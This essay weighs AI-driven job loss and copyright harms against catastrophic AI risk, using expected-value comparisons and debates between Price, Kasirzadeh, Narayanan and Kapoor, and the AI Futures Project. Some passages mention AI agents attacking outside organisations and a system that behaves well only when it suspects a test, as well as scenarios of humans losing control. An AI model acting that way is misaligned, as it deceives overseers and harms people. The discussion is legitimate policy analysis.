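Uncertainty about how many jobs AI has eliminated gives legislators another reason to hesitate to act on job loss. Most of the six bills that GovAI reviewed would fund better data or training, and GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Even a senator who has never thought about extinction could read the payroll studies and be unsure whether to vote for an expensive new benefit.

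## How can such different harms be weighed against each other?

A senator with money for one new programme may have to choose between retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and funding research on keeping AI under human control. Job loss is much more likely, but catastrophe would be much worse. Economists often compare such harms by multiplying the size of each by its probability, which gives the expected harm.

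*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, with each mistake costing $500,000 in liability claims. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital with 100,000 consultations can plan around that number because its actual average will probably be close to it. An average is a much less natural guide to the risk of human extinction, which can happen only once.

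### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) proposes that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He and Connelly had already criticised the *Nature* editorial on "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and he suspects that its editors overlooked this rule. He wants the rule to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

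His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100. At that risk, a given launch would probably go well, but nobody should need proof that an explosion is likely before agreeing to wait for warmer weather.

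Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide for a technology that might kill everyone. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Ruth, the software engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in many millions, could ignore the risk under this limit. At least half of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance at 5% or more, which is well above it.

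Price also argues that the two sides don't have an equal burden of proof, a point he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas. In her comparison, an emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the danger from AI should be treated like a possible heart attack, so anyone who wants to set it aside needs a far stronger case than anyone who wants to investigate it.

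This is convincing when a false alarm does little harm. An unnecessary heart test takes a few hours of a patient's time, and an unnecessary safety audit costs an AI company some money. A ten-year halt to AI development could delay medicines that would have saved many lives, so people who propose one need strong evidence too. The rule is also only about which dangers deserve attention. The senator would still have to decide how much to spend on each, and Price himself wants governments to deal with both short-term and long-term risks.

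Price considers two objections. One is that NASA's engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, since nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either. He adds that people who manage risks routinely rely on experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that people still have to decide when they lack good numbers. But as he acknowledges, Thiokol's engineers had designed the system they were worried about, while AI researchers are judging systems that don't exist yet.

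The other objection, Pascal's mugging, is named after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the amount until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In the same way, someone could block any new technology by describing a big enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point and says people have to rely on experts to screen out absurd claims. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

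If the chance really is 5%, the argument isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. But a critic who thinks the chance is one in a billion won't be persuaded by other people's estimates of 5%. The estimated harm can also grow without limit if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. Müller and Spielkamp object to counting future people this way, so the example below counts only people alive today.

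### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is certain to cost five million workers $100,000 each over the next ten years, for a total of $500 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and that we value each death at $1 million. The loss would be $8,000 trillion, about eighty times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that amount, but expressing the loss in dollars puts deaths and lost pay in the same unit.

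The two expected harms are equal when the chance of catastrophe is $500 billion divided by $8,000 trillion, or one in 16,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Compared with $500 billion in lost pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $800 million | 625 times smaller |
| 1 in 16,000 | $500 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | 16 times larger |
| 2% | $160 trillion | 320 times larger |
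| 10% | $800 trillion | 1,600 times larger |

Ruth would put job loss first by a wide margin. Priya, the nurse, gives catastrophe a 2% chance but ranks job loss first because it is nearly certain. If she cared only about expected harm, she would have to change her mind.

The other inputs matter less than the probability. If ten times as many workers lost their jobs, the two harms would be equal at a probability of one in 1,600. If each death counted as $13 million, roughly the value American transport officials use, they would be equal at about one in 208,000. But Hubinger's 10% is a million times one in 10 million, so people who disagree about the probability will rarely settle the argument by correcting the other inputs.

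### What would an extra dollar achieve?

Even a senator who accepted the 2% figure would have no reason to spend all the money on preventing catastrophe. The money should go where it prevents the most harm, and spending can't always reduce the bigger problem.

Suppose the senator has $5 billion to spend, and a retraining scheme costing that much would prevent a tenth of the job losses, saving workers $50 billion. Spending the same amount on research into controlling AI would do as much good if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 160,000, from 2% to 1.999375%.

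Supporters of the research can say that this is a very low target, since the research would need to remove only one part in 3,200 of the danger. Critics can reply that nobody would ever know whether it had. Officials could test the retraining scheme by offering places by lottery and comparing the winners' later earnings with the losers'. They couldn't test the research this way, because the next century will happen only once and they can't compare humanity's chances of survival with and without it.

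The research could also increase the risk. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of policies on AI risk are uncertain in direction as well as size. For example, research might make a dangerous model seem safe enough to sell. If the research has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by one in 500,000 on average. That reduction is worth $16 billion, which makes retraining the better choice.

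Ruth can favor the retraining scheme without this argument. At her odds, removing the danger completely would be worth less than a billion dollars, so even perfect research would be a worse use of the money. Priya needs the argument to justify funding retraining, which she trusts to work, while agreeing that catastrophe is the larger expected harm. If someone showed her that a particular safety test reliably stopped AI agents from attacking outsiders, she would have a reason to move some of the money.

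### What a total in dollars leaves out

Human extinction can't be reversed or compensated for, which gives people a reason to do more to prevent it than the number of deaths alone would justify. A worker who loses a job may find another, and a government that neglected her can compensate her later. Some job losses are permanent, and a 58-year-old lorry driver may never work again, but his country can still support him.

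Adding up dollars also ignores how the losses are distributed. Five million people losing $100,000 each and 500 million people losing $1,000 each produce the same total, but losing $100,000 can force a family out of its home. Many people also think someone already in trouble has a stronger claim to help than someone who might be in trouble later. These are good reasons to give job loss more weight than its dollar total alone would justify. The total still matters, though, because a catastrophe would kill poor and unemployed people along with everyone else.

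Copyright fits this kind of calculation worst. Nadia, the novelist whose thriller a developer copied, might be owed $3,000, which is negligible compared with $8,000 trillion. But if the company violated her rights, it owes her the money even if other problems are far larger, just as a court would make a burglar return a stolen television. People who worry about catastrophe can make a similar argument about rights. Most of the eight billion people in the example never agreed to let a few companies risk their lives, and they would have a complaint even if no catastrophe happened.

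Restrictions on AI also raise a question about rights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They observed that this principle motivated many opponents of California's failed 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, who thought the government was exceeding its authority. The principle is easier to apply to a law that restricts only the people who benefit from it. When a company's release of a model may endanger others, reasonable people can also reject being exposed to that danger.

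### Choosing policies without a forecast

Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement with Lazar, has since made a broader argument with Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the Industrial Revolution did, but they call it "normal" because they expect the change to be gradual and people to remain in control.

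"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already either going to hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The paper contrasts this with a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, where more research won't remove much of the uncertainty because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet.

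They also reject the kind of multiplication in the table above. A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no precise model, so they regard its probabilities as personal judgements without a solid basis.

They would therefore choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They describe several such policies as "no regret", including support for a free press and fair labour markets, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, and protection for whistleblowers.

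The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligent AI. It disputes the contrast between forecasting AI risk and forecasting nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%, so forecasters don't have a firm estimate of that risk either. The group concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

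The group's more important objection is that people who don't know whether something is dangerous shouldn't act as if it were safe. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. The group admits that other scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing, and asks only that people use their best judgement instead of waiting for certainty.

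That is right, although Covid was a favourable example. There had been pandemics before, and by March 2020 doctors were treating patients and could watch case numbers grow. AI agents have now attacked real organisations, but nobody has seen the later steps towards a permanent loss of control.

AI Futures Project also argues for preparing early even if the danger is 50 years away. People now wish that earlier doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics, because some bacteria have become resistant to almost all of these drugs. Tomas, the retired civil servant, would leave misalignment to later generations because they will know more. He has to explain why AI is different from antibiotics. He could say that antibiotics were already in use, so doctors knew what to stop doing.

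Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch misaligned systems in time. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible steals them, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before they would let it run a factory. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this, since AISI stopped its test soon after finding the problem. But a system that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the early trials and be allowed to run the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have an advantage because they can look inside the model.

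In the July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. That condition is fair, and it means his opponents could accept the whole framework and still want to prepare for the break, since preparations may take longer than the time between the warning and the break.

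Both groups agreed on a lot in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. They consider alignment unsolved and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. None of them would let today's AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on its own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right precisely because AI isn't normal.

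These agreements are valuable because nobody had to give up a forecast to reach them, but nothing on the joint list would pay a dismissed call-centre worker or a novelist. *AI as Normal Technology* proposes helping such people with stronger safety nets and with taxes on AI companies to fund the arts and journalism. Those measures cost money that could be spent elsewhere, so the senator still has to choose what to fund.

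### Could job loss lead to catastrophe?

The senator's two problems, treated separately so far, may be connected. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in 2019 that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that today's decisions limit later choices. If hospitals and banks reorganise around AI agents that nobody can inspect, a government that wants inspections in 2035 will have to disrupt those institutions. Price also thinks researchers who specialise in only one kind of risk waste effort, and he credits Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher with a similar argument.

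Kasirzadeh argues that ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

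In her account, a disturbance spreads from one system to others that depend on it. Each failure then makes the others worse, until a small additional shock causes a collapse. In her imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made it hard to know what is true, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Society might survive any one of these, but a government that has lost its tax revenue and its citizens' trust would struggle to restore order after a long blackout.

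This thought experiment shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about accumulating social harms, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route that needs no final shock. Governments and companies depend on ordinary people, so they have to give them some attention. If dockworkers strike, nobody unloads the ships, and if enough taxpayers leave, the state can't pay its soldiers. Once machines unload the ships and AI companies provide most of the tax revenue, a government could ignore the dockworkers with few consequences. People would lose influence over the economy, culture and politics one job at a time, and each step might look like a sensible way to save money.

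Humanity could permanently lose control even if every AI system did just what its owner wanted. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't necessarily involve misalignment, so tests of whether agents attack outsiders wouldn't detect it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widely used AI to displaced workers who can't afford basic necessities. Because no single system causes the problem, it concludes that much of the work of preventing it is managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. On this view, employment policy is part of the work on existential risk.

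In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks these accounts make people far too passive. He points out that in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, each problem makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone fights back. Real societies have strikes, elections and lawsuits. Hollywood's writers have already bargained over AI, and three states have passed rules on AI layoffs.

His objection is strongest for the early stages. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would work less well after machines had replaced most of them. Voters might keep their influence for longer, since people can vote whether or not employers need them. Jedlička also warns that the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

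The payroll evidence on young Americans shows at most the first step, and nobody has shown that weaker hiring has reduced their political influence. If the link is real, the earlier calculation undervalues retraining. Suppose the $5 billion scheme kept people economically useful and so also lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 1.6 million. It would then be worth $55 billion instead of $50 billion.

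### Remedies that help with both, and remedies that conflict

Some measures would reduce both near-term harms and catastrophic risk, while others would reduce one but increase the other. The effects in this table are plausible but not proven.

| Measure | Job loss and copyright | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for important decisions | Preserves some jobs | Gives people a chance to stop a harmful action |
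| Publishing what a model was trained on | Helps authors find out whether a company used their work | Helps outside researchers study why a model behaves as it does |
| Slower AI development | Gives workers time to retrain, but delays new jobs and products | Gives researchers time to work on alignment |
| Income support paid for by AI taxes | Protects people who lose their jobs | Doesn't make AI systems safer, and may leave the state dependent on AI companies |
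| Compulsory payment for training data | Pays authors and artists | May slow training, but favours the richest developers |
| Limiting powerful models to a few companies | Gives those companies more power over workers and customers | Leaves fewer developers to supervise |
| Releasing models for anyone to download | Gives small firms an alternative to the largest companies | Makes a dangerous model impossible to recall |

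A slowdown is the most ambitious of the measures that could serve both causes. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. People use the extra time to solve alignment and spread the benefits of AI widely. But the economy still grows extraordinarily fast, so a call-centre worker might have only a little longer to find another career. The plan also depends on two rival governments keeping an agreement that each would gain by breaking.

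The sharpest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. If one misaligned system could end civilisation, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched companies build such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach "nonproliferation", after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and think it would worsen more familiar problems. A handful of companies with no outside competitors could raise prices and dictate terms to publishers. If most businesses relied on the same model, a flaw in it would expose all of them at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work, because a half-strict measure could bring some of the harms of both approaches.

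The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their confidence about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal at all and argued that its unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They point out that uranium enrichment is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can watch, and AI has no equivalent. Since freely available models are only months behind the best ones, restrictions would gain a few months unless governments kept tightening them. They would rather spend the money on helping hospitals, schools and power companies withstand attacks, a strategy they call resilience. RAND, an American research organisation,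 adds that resilience could benefit countries that adopt AI later, if early leaders suffer expensive disruptions.

Resilience is a good defense against criminals who use chatbots, the main subject of that essay. It is less clear that a well-defended hospital would help against a system that could outplan everyone trying to control it. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience even though it is less intrusive than restricting companies. Legislators must fund it and many agencies must cooperate, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Retraining and safety nets have the same political disadvantage.

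For now, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can repeal a subsidy or a competition rule, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.
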